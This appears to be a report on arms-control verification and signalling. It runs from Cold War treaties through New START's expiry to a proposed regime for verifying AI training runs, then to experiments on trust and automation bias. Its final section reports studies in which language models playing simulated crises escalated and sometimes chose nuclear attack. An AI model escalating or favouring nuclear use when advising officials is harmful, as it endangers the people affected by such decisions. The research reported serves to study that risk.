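| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Inspections until 2001, and satellites | 31 years | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
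| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchanges, notifications and satellites | 15 years, the first nine with inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

### The test-ban talks of 1963

In early 1963 American and Soviet diplomats were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were a major obstacle because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by visiting the site, but they might also spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a seismologist.

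A hypothetical example shows how much the extra four inspections might have helped. Suppose 70 tremors a year look suspicious and inspectors choose among them at random. If one is a secret test, three inspections have a 4 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 10 per cent chance. If a state needs five secret tests to develop a new warhead, the chances of finding at least one rise to 20 and 42 per cent. Seven inspections might therefore deter a series of tests, but even seven would probably miss a single one. Better seismology would help more. If it cut the suspicious tremors from 70 to 14, three inspections would have a 21 per cent chance of finding a single test.

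Opponents of a test ban also pointed to cavity decoupling, setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. The effect was real, but a cheating state would have to find the right geology, dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the work, and nobody knew how hard that would be. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences of getting caught.

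The United States and the Soviet Union ended up banning only the tests they could detect from outside. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, did not cover underground tests, and both superpowers continued them for decades. Neither government had to know the other's intentions to sign it. The treaty also revealed little about those intentions, since a government could comply with it and still build a much larger arsenal. Both governments wanted to end radioactive fallout, whatever they thought of each other, and the treaty ended most of it.

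### Satellites as inspectors

By 1972 satellites could check much of what inspectors could not. SALT I, the first agreement to limit the superpowers' long-range missiles, froze the number of launchers. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences, because a side that could shoot down the missiles that survived its first strike would have less reason to fear retaliation. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a survey from the Center for a New American Security, both agreements left each side to check the other by its own means, such as satellite photographs. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the agreements limited.

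Satellites made agreement possible without visits to any base, but they also determined what the United States and the Soviet Union could limit. A satellite can count silos but not the warheads on the missile inside. SALT I therefore did not limit warheads, and both sides enlarged their arsenals within its terms by fitting more warheads to each missile.

In 1983 American satellites spotted the best-known violation of the ABM Treaty, a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. A radar of that size takes years to build, so the United States found it well before it could operate.

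Neither agreement changed American beliefs about Soviet aims much. Yarhi-Milo found that intelligence analysts in the late 1970s still treated the growth of Soviet strategic forces as evidence of hostile intentions. Under SALT, the Soviet Union had never agreed to stop that growth, only to keep part of it within known limits.

The Soviet Union had said that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be a reason to leave START, the 1991 treaty that cut strategic arsenals. When the United States did withdraw in 2002, Russia stayed in START and negotiated the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) with the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

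### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the real cause but could not prove it, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect. Under the illustrative payoffs used above, where compliance is worth 3 a year, the prospect of detection after 17 years would deter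 a state only if undetected cheating was worth no more than about 3.4 a year.

Unlike the missile agreements, the Biological Weapons Convention required states to know each other's intentions, because they had almost nothing else to rely on. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. In Kydd's theory, this should have been persuasive, since a greedy state would have been reluctant to do the same. But it failed to reassure Soviet officials because they could not see that the American programme had ended, and many assumed that it had continued in secret. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, said he believed this until he toured the old American sites in late 1991.

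Governments later tried and failed to add inspections. Daley, drawing on Vaynman and Volpe, explains that part of the difficulty was physical. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Political disputes, including those over export controls and research on defences against germ attacks, also hindered the effort.

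### Inspectors on missile bases

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. This made compliance much easier to check, because any such missile was a violation and inspectors did not have to find out which kind of warhead it carried. The CNAS survey notes that several Cold War treaties similarly limited a type of missile that outsiders could recognise, although the real concern was the warhead.

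The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in three years and let each other watch. The Arms Control Association's *New START* describes the first day of inspections in 1988, when an American team visited a Soviet base for nuclear-armed missiles and a Soviet team arrived at Travis Air Force Base in California. Opening its bases was itself a sacrifice for a state as secretive as the Soviet Union. Reagan had revised his view of Soviet aims before the inspections began, so they cannot explain his change of mind, though Gorbachev's agreement to them in December 1987 may have contributed.

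The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in August 2019 the United States left the treaty. That made New START the last nuclear arms agreement between the two countries, according to *New START Treaty*, a chronology from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington. The INF inspectors had visited declared sites, so even if they had stayed, they might well have missed a new missile that Russia built and tested elsewhere. American intelligence found the missile without them, but the United States could not persuade Russia to give it up.

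The treaty had also become less valuable to both countries because it did not bind China, which could build as many such missiles as it liked. Suspicion over one agreement weakened support for another. In May 2014, according to NTI, the House of Representatives voted to block Pentagon spending on New START until Russia complied with its other commitments.

### How New START worked

Washington and Moscow signed the treaty with the least verification when their relations were friendliest. The 2002 treaty, SORT, limited deployed strategic warheads but had no inspection system of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* suggests that after the Cold War each country may have had more confidence in the other's intentions. They could also still rely on START's inspectors until that treaty expired in December 2009. In June 2010, the general in charge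 of American nuclear forces told Congress that without a new treaty "we have no insight into what they're doing" (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*).

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave each side seven years to reach its limits. The starting figures below are from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, and the 2018 figures are from the Arms Control Association.

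| | Limit | United States, 2011 | United States, 2018 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 652 | 521 | 527 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |

The warhead figures understate what the two countries could use. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it might carry as many as 16 to 20. The reason was that neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

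Each side could make 18 inspections a year at short notice, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived, the hosts had to declare how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead to hide its design, so the inspectors learned very little beyond the number.

Random checks of ten missiles a year were good at catching the violations that mattered most. Suppose Russia had 500 missiles on duty and secretly put two extra warheads on 50 of them, for a total of 100 undeclared warheads. Ten checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If Russia cheated on only ten missiles, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent, but it would gain only 20 warheads.

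Between inspections, the two governments exchanged full figures twice a year and told each other when weapons moved or changed status. Russia had to announce each new solid-fuelled missile 48 hours before it left the factory at Votkinsk, which helped American satellites track it. The two sides had carried out 252 inspections by February 2018. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*, they had exchanged 23,609 notifications by 7 April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. That was an average of nearly six a day for eleven years.

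The United States learned a great deal about Russian missiles from the messages exchanged under New START, but almost nothing about what Russia would do next. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, and both times American officials judged that it was complying with the treaty. Russia could comply without having good intentions, so its compliance was not evidence of them.

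### Suspension and expiry

The United States and Russia paused inspections under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors back, complaining that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms control talks. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sending data, and Washington then withheld its own. According to the U.S. State Department (2023), the United States kept notifying Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

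The inspectors' contribution became clearer after they left. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and Washington judged that it probably stayed under the limit until the end of that year. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) gave a less certain assessment of 2024. It stated with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits, but said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number" for part of the year.

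Michaela Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, called that phrase "obvious gaslighting", since the United States could no longer monitor compliance. She is right that American officials could not count the warheads, and the State Department admitted that satellites and other national means could not replace inspections. But the United States could still watch bases and storage sites from outside, and loading hundreds of extra warheads would involve a lot of work there. A large violation would therefore have been difficult to hide, even though small ones had become hard to rule out.

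In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, he told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that he would get a better agreement and wanted China in it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that this was the first time since 1972 that no treaty limited strategic nuclear weapons.

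### Arms control in late 2026

No successor to the treaty is in sight. In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the Trump administration had promised a new era of arms control after the treaty expired but had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such talks, but little on the public record contradicts him. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. It doubts that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear powers.

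On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that they set no date for the dialogue and did not mention negotiations on limiting arsenals. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. A government loses nothing by making such a declaration, whatever its plans, so the declaration is very weak evidence of restraint.

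China objects to three-way talks mainly because its arsenal is much smaller. Kommersant's *Три в уме* ("Three in Mind") cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates of 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China. Russia wants any wider deal to count the British and French arsenals, but Britain and France refuse for the same reason as China. Kommersant reports that Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, has since told the Doha Forum that going back to the old agreements would hardly be useful.

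A third power makes arms limits difficult to agree on. Suppose the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, because it might have to deter both at once, and Russia insists on as many as the United States. If the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals are a, r and c, the first demand is a ≥ r + c and the second is r ≥ a. Both can be met only if c is zero. Otherwise, the United States or Russia would have to accept a smaller force than it wants, or the treaty would have to limit something other than totals.

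The Limited Test Ban Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have remained in force since February, and the world's stockpile is still about 12,000 warheads, down from 70,000 in the mid-1980s. But Washington and Moscow no longer have treaty inspections or data exchanges, so they have to base their plans on what they can learn from satellites and spies.

### Forty-four attempts at restraint

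Six agreements are too few to show what usually works. The CNAS survey by Scharre and Lamberth (2022) lists 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Their verdicts on these attempts fall into six rough groups.

| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Blinding lasers; weapons on the Moon; limits on strategic nuclear forces |
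| Generally successful, with exceptions | 9 | Biological weapons; chemical weapons; the spread of nuclear weapons |
| Short-lived, or later collapsed | 6 | The ABM and INF treaties; naval limits between the world wars |
| Mixed or partial | 4 | Incendiary weapons; exports of missile technology |
| Failed | 6 | The medieval ban on crossbows; rules for submarine warfare |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned or barbed arrows |

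Scharre and Lamberth explain the pattern by how much states want restraint and how feasible it is. How much they want it depends on how useful a weapon is and how horrible or destabilising it seems. Restraint is more feasible when the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice, each side can see whether the other is complying, and few countries have to agree. "No gas" worked better than rules that allowed submarines to attack some ships but not others, because the practical difficulties of submarine warfare made such rules hard to keep. The US-Soviet treaties had complicated rules, but only two parties had to agree on them and they applied in peacetime.

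Scharre and Lamberth's list does not include knowing a rival's intentions, although they say arms control takes some trust. They think states keep their word in wartime mostly because they fear the enemy will answer in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against countries that could retaliate with it.

The survey shows the range of cases better than it shows how likely an agreement is to succeed. It counts a case as a success if states held back, whether or not the agreement was the reason, so the ban on weapons on the Moon gets the same rating as a treaty that scrapped missiles. SALT I, SALT II, START, SORT and New START share a single row. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as generally successful even though one of its three depositary governments violated it on an enormous scale. All three tacit understandings on the list succeeded, perhaps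 only because failed ones left no record. Since Scharre and Lamberth drew their factors from earlier studies and these same histories, the cases cannot also independently test those factors.

### Did states give up only what they never wanted?

Sceptics can use this list to argue that treaties merely record what governments would have done anyway, in which case their long lives prove little. No government was about to build a missile base on the Moon. Russia was already below two of New START's three limits when the treaty took effect, and the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank in Moscow, describes the limits as a comfortable level for both countries.

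New START's figures suggest that its limits constrained both Russia and the United States. Russia's count of deployed warheads rose to 1,796 by late 2016, fell to 1,561 the next year and was 1,444 when the limits took effect. Some of the rise may have come from new missiles entering service before old ones left it, but Russia still had to reduce its count by the treaty's deadline. The United States removed more than 300 launchers and bombers and stopped at exactly 800, the treaty's limit. Russia's last declared warhead count was one below the maximum allowed. Governments that did not want more weapons would be unlikely to end up so close to the limits.

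The INF Treaty is harder still for sceptics to explain, because both sides had recently paid for the missiles they destroyed. Chemical weapons are useful in battle too, since even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing. The Biological Weapons Convention also counts against the sceptics' objection, because the Soviet Union agreed to ban a weapon that it very much wanted, and built it in violation of the treaty.

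A weaker form of the objection is probably correct. Governments sign limits they can tolerate, and the biggest powers have never given up a weapon they thought they needed to survive. But a limit that a state can tolerate today may still restrain it later, when a new leader or a crisis makes a larger force look attractive. With AI, no government yet knows what it would be giving up. Scharre and Lamberth think this makes limits easier to agree on in one way, because no army depends on a weapon that doesn't exist yet, but harder in another, because states hesitate to renounce a weapon that might prove decisive.

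### Proving that something is absent

Inspectors under a missile treaty check that a rival has no more missiles than it declares, but under an AI agreement they would often have to confirm that something isn't happening at all. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, tests the comparison on a hypothetical agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a set amount of computation before it starts. The agreement would give each side warning without capping anything. Even this depends on both sides wanting warning more than the chance to surprise the other, which they might not if a small lead could become permanent.

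A clean report is stronger evidence of compliance when monitors were more likely to catch a violation. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is conducting a secret run, and that monitoring would catch one 80 per cent of the time. If monitors find nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent (ignoring false alarms). If monitoring would catch a run only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. A colleague who accepts the 80 per cent detection rate but starts out 60 per cent sure that China is cheating would still put the chance at about 23 per cent after a clean report, which is higher than the first official's initial estimate. Because they started with different views of China, the two will disagree about whether the verification is good enough, even though they agree on how likely it is to catch a violation.

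Daley's first warning applies Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection and secrets to data centres. To tell whether a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work.

New START is an encouraging precedent because inspectors could count covered warheads without learning their design. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls "filterability": the inspected country could check what monitors had collected and kept. He admits that whether this would work against a determined state is conjecture. Software is also harder to inspect than warheads because, as the CNAS survey points out, a state could update it after the inspectors left.

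He also warns that better monitoring can mean better spying. An AI system good enough to spot a secret training run could also combine harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and power-use data to work out a rival's development schedule. A government deciding what data to disclose would have to consider what future systems could learn from it.

The third concerns politics. Opponents of an AI agreement could treat every imaginable method of evasion as proof that verification is hopeless, as happened with the cavities in the test-ban debate. Some methods would be real problems. A developer might split a training run among several companies, or train more efficiently and produce a dangerous model below the threshold. Some models also gain new abilities when they are given more computation during use, which involves no new training run to declare.

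Daley thinks the three problems make each other worse. Fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and opponents use the doubt to demand more access, which revives the fear of spying. The treaty record suggests that governments can break this cycle when they want an agreement badly enough. In 1963 Moscow refused to allow more than a few inspections, but in 1988 it opened its missile bases to inspectors. As Jervis noted, the main change between those years was in the Soviet government.

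Speed may be a harder difference to overcome. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it could have worked, but monitors who discovered a training run after it had finished would be too late if the developer had already copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance. He also wants scientists from both countries to start testing methods before negotiations begin. An international group of seismologists and other experts did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing methods that governments later wrote into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Their work largely answered the technical question that had divided Khrushchev and Kennedy. The treaty has still not come into force because several governments whose ratification it needs, including the United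 States and China, have never ratified it.

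## Experiments with people on signals and trust

Gorbachev's treaty, troop withdrawals and reforms came so close together that historians cannot tell how much each one changed Reagan's mind. Experimenters can instead vary a single signal at random and compare how people respond. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, did this for sunk costs, which a sender incurs at the start and cannot recover.

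In Quek's games, one player (the sender) threatened another (the receiver) and could pay to back up the threat. Quek randomly gave some senders high resolve, meaning a strong reason to fight. These senders paid more often, as the theory predicts, but receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid. The receivers missed useful evidence. Suppose half of all senders are resolved, and 60 per cent of resolved senders pay but only 20 per cent of the others do. A payment should then raise a receiver's estimate that the sender is resolved from 50 to 75 per cent. Senders expected paying to make them seem more resolved. A government that makes a sacrifice to show its resolve may likewise wrongly believe that its rival has understood.

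### Four ways to back a threat

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested the four kinds of costly signal described earlier in an experiment with 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

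| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the first three rows, a low cost did no better than no cost. Ratings were slightly lower with a low cost, but each difference is small enough to be chance. James Fearon had suggested that a low-cost signal might backfire by revealing that the sender was unwilling to bear a higher cost. The cost to senders in the 2016 games was also low, at 2 on a ten-point scale, which may be why receivers ignored them. High costs clearly helped with sunk costs, and somewhat less clearly with tied hands. For instalment costs, the difference between a high cost and none was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), although the paper's abstract describes all four kinds as effective when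 the cost is high.

Only reducible costs, which X had already paid and would get back if it carried out the threat, made the threat more credible at each step. Quek gives examples from the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo, which cost something at the time but would have made a war less costly. A report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties reached Khrushchev just before he wrote his letter offering a settlement.

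The first column is a reason for some caution about ranking the four kinds. None of the threats in it carried a cost, so their ratings should be about the same, but they range from 3.11 to 4.45. Differences in wording alone probably account for this 1.34-point gap, which is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind except reducible costs. Reducible costs also started with the lowest rating and, at high cost, had almost the same rating as tied hands. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for a ranking of the four kinds than for the finding that large costs persuade more than small ones.

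### From threats to reassurance

Quek's senders wanted to look willing to fight, whereas a state offering reassurance wants to look unwilling to attack. An act that serves one of these aims can undermine the other. Carl Spaatz, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, told Congress that civilian shelters could be among the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. A government that built shelters out of fear might therefore have seemed to be preparing for war.

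To reassure, a reducible cost would have to work in reverse, with the sender recovering its deposit only if it keeps the peace. Patell and Guest's proposed escrow of AI chips works this way. Quek's results give some hope that even a modest deposit would make a reassurance somewhat more credible, but he asked participants only about threats.

He tested promises separately in a 2017 study, summarised in the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* listing, and found that leaders lose public support if they enter a conflict after promising not to fight. Part of the loss is a penalty for inconsistency, and the rest is the credit they would have earned by staying out. A public promise of restraint can therefore constrain a leader, at least where the public would notice if the leader broke it.

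Yoder and Haynes ran the most direct test of reassurance, a laboratory version of Kydd's model, at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and made each a security seeker or a greedy player. The second round used the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 from earlier in this report, with the top two swapped for greedy players, and participants earned a third of a dollar per point. The first round was worth between one-fifth and two times as much as the second. Players knew their own type, but only the probability that their partner was a security seeker, which was one in three, one in two or two in three.

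Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. When first-round stakes were lowest, security seekers made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move revealed little about which type of player had made it. When stakes were highest, they made nearly 85 per cent of the cooperative moves, but they were much less willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most in the second round when first-round stakes had been between these extremes.

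But when the odds were one in three, these pairs still failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism may describe how people think, even though its logic fails for perfectly rational states.

A small doubt about whether other players would hold back could produce the same result. Suppose both rounds have equal stakes, the odds are one in three, and a share s of security seekers hold back in the first round. Compared with arming, a security seeker who holds back loses an average of 1 − 2s/3 points in the first round and gains 2s/3 in the second. Holding back is worthwhile only if s is at least three-quarters. A security seeker who expects more than a quarter of the others to arm should therefore arm too, which gives the others more reason to arm. The players may have been responding rationally to each other's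 fear.

Better information may not be enough when power is shifting. In laboratory games Quek published in 2015, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict, and adding private information to a game with shifting power made no significant difference. In another set of his games, players had a nuclear option and an advantage if they struck first. Pairs mostly stayed peaceful, but groups of more than two were much more likely to use it. This is discouraging for the three-way rivalry among the United States, Russia and China, though a laboratory game leaves out most of what restrains a nuclear power.

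### Seeing the rival's side

Thompson's advice to Kennedy suggests that leaders would do better if they looked at a dispute as their rival does. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek tested this idea in parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, prompting some respondents to take the other country's perspective. They found signs of the security dilemma in both publics, which were especially strong among Chinese respondents, according to an early summary.

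In the early summary, taking the other side's perspective changed respondents' policy preferences significantly, but could often lead to escalation rather than cooperation. The abstract of the published version, from 2024, makes the more limited claim that perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals. One plausible reason is that people who already consider a rival hostile will imagine hostile plans when they put themselves in its place.

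The evidence on perspective-taking is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey and experimental data from the two countries, finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, but that changes in how people saw the security dilemma explained only a limited part of this effect. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. For now, a government would be unwise to count on perspective-taking to calm its public. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for American policymakers and security practitioners, Abbe (2026) also warns that using perspective-taking to correct misperception carries risks.

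These results apply less to diplomats such as Thompson, who knew Khrushchev well, because survey participants had to imagine another point of view without that kind of knowledge.

In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) reminded people of four considerations that are supposed to ease the security dilemma, and none of the reminders easily reduced the sense of threat either. Their surveys of Americans and Chinese, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, prompted respondents to consider whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, how far the two economies depend on each other, the effect of nuclear weapons, or the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. The first is one of Jervis's two conditions for a milder security dilemma. But Jervis was writing about what armies actually buy, and people may reasonably respond less to a reminder than to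 a rival that scraps its bombers.

*The Damocles Delusion* reports an experiment in the United States in which rising power made people perceive more threat than declining power did. It also analyses American foreign policy documents from the Cold War and finds that a sense of American power was associated with a stronger perception of threat from the Soviet Union and China. If governments react the same way, a country that gains a lead in AI could become more suspicious of its rivals just as those rivals begin to need reassurance from it.

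### Accidents by a rival's machines

In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied how AI affects military decisions in a crisis. In a talk at the Cato Institute, Lin-Greenberg described survey experiments with American national security practitioners, whose decisions changed significantly when either their own forces or a rival's used AI.

Just Security described experts as reluctant to forgive a machine's mistaken shoot-down, even though a software fault suggests that nobody intended the attack. But a state that had ordered the attack could easily offer the same excuse. If experts refuse to accept it, governments have less reason to blame their machines and more reason to test them. The danger is that a state will retaliate for a real accident. An agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, which Horowitz favours, might reduce that danger if it set out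 in advance what evidence each side would hand over.

Delegation could also change the meaning of a deliberate signal. If a state's automated defences will fire whatever its leaders later decide, the state has tied its hands more tightly than it could with a speech. Its threat should be easier to believe, but its leaders would find it harder to promise to hold fire if the rival backs off. The experiments by Quek and by Yoder and Haynes didn't test this, because their senders were always countries or people.

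### Advice from a machine

People also have to judge advice from their own side's machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten timed images. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

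People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The figure for the most knowledgeable people is based on a small group, though, as only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

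Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. Participants got about 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had very little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked more closely at bad AI advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey, all 25 or younger and with some university education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the survey group. These figures understate how readily people follow wrong advice, because the advice was right in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, based on the study's statistical model, was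 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference in skill and for background in AI, so skill alone probably doesn't explain it. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training may be the reason, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of the kind of person who goes to West Point, or of the three years of public exposure to AI between the surveys. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

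Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as a sign of distrust in algorithms. This figure is probably too high. The public sample should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice in total, and they count 1,592, so their count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer. A participant who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice.

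Ignoring a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

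These results apply least well to a warning of attack, because Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance only in rounds where participants could check the advice against the picture. A duty officer who sees a report of incoming missiles may have nothing to check it against, as Petrov found in 1983. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put people in a position like Petrov's with an AI system advising them, and reports evidence of automation bias there too.

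### From participants to leaders

Presidents are older and more experienced than student participants, and their decisions have higher stakes than a game played for a dollar. Kertzer examined 162 pairs of experimental results in which researchers had given the same treatment to political elites and to the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their political attitudes came from the makeup of the groups rather than from elites' expertise. These findings make it harder to dismiss an experiment just because its participants were ordinary people.

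Leaders also take advice, so Kertzer and three colleagues tested whether groups are less prone than individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices, such as undervaluing a concession because a rival offered it. In three large experiments, groups with or without a leader were just as biased as individuals, and diverse groups did no better.

The lack of realistic detail is a more serious concern. When Kertzer and other colleagues reran several well-known survey experiments, adding context weakened the effects. Quek deliberately left national identities and past behaviour out of his story of Country X and Country Z. The differences he found would probably be smaller if the countries were China and the United States and respondents had decades of history in mind.

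For some questions, the public is the right group to study, because leaders worry about what citizens will accept. In 2015 Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked people in China how they would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial crisis. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader accepted United Nations mediation, appealed to China's peaceful identity or cited the harm conflict would do to China's development. It fell below the baseline when he backed down after American military threats. Even a credible threat may therefore make it harder for a Chinese leader to give way.

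Small payments and one-off decisions are harder to correct for. A student can learn from losing a dollar to the wrong partner, but a government may not survive the same mistake, so leaders could well be more cautious than the players at Purdue. On the other hand, those players met a randomly chosen partner in each game and could not build a record with anyone, whereas Reagan had almost three years to watch Gorbachev before he signed the INF Treaty.

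## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can also run simulated crises with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as often as they like. The results matter mostly because officials may ask such models for advice. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving chatbots control of nuclear missiles, but that strategists already get advice from models.

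Juan-Pablo Rivera, Max Lamparth and four colleagues started this line of work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, a single model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models tested, among them GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers.

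A second study that year, led by Lamparth, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were more aggressive than the experts and that their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

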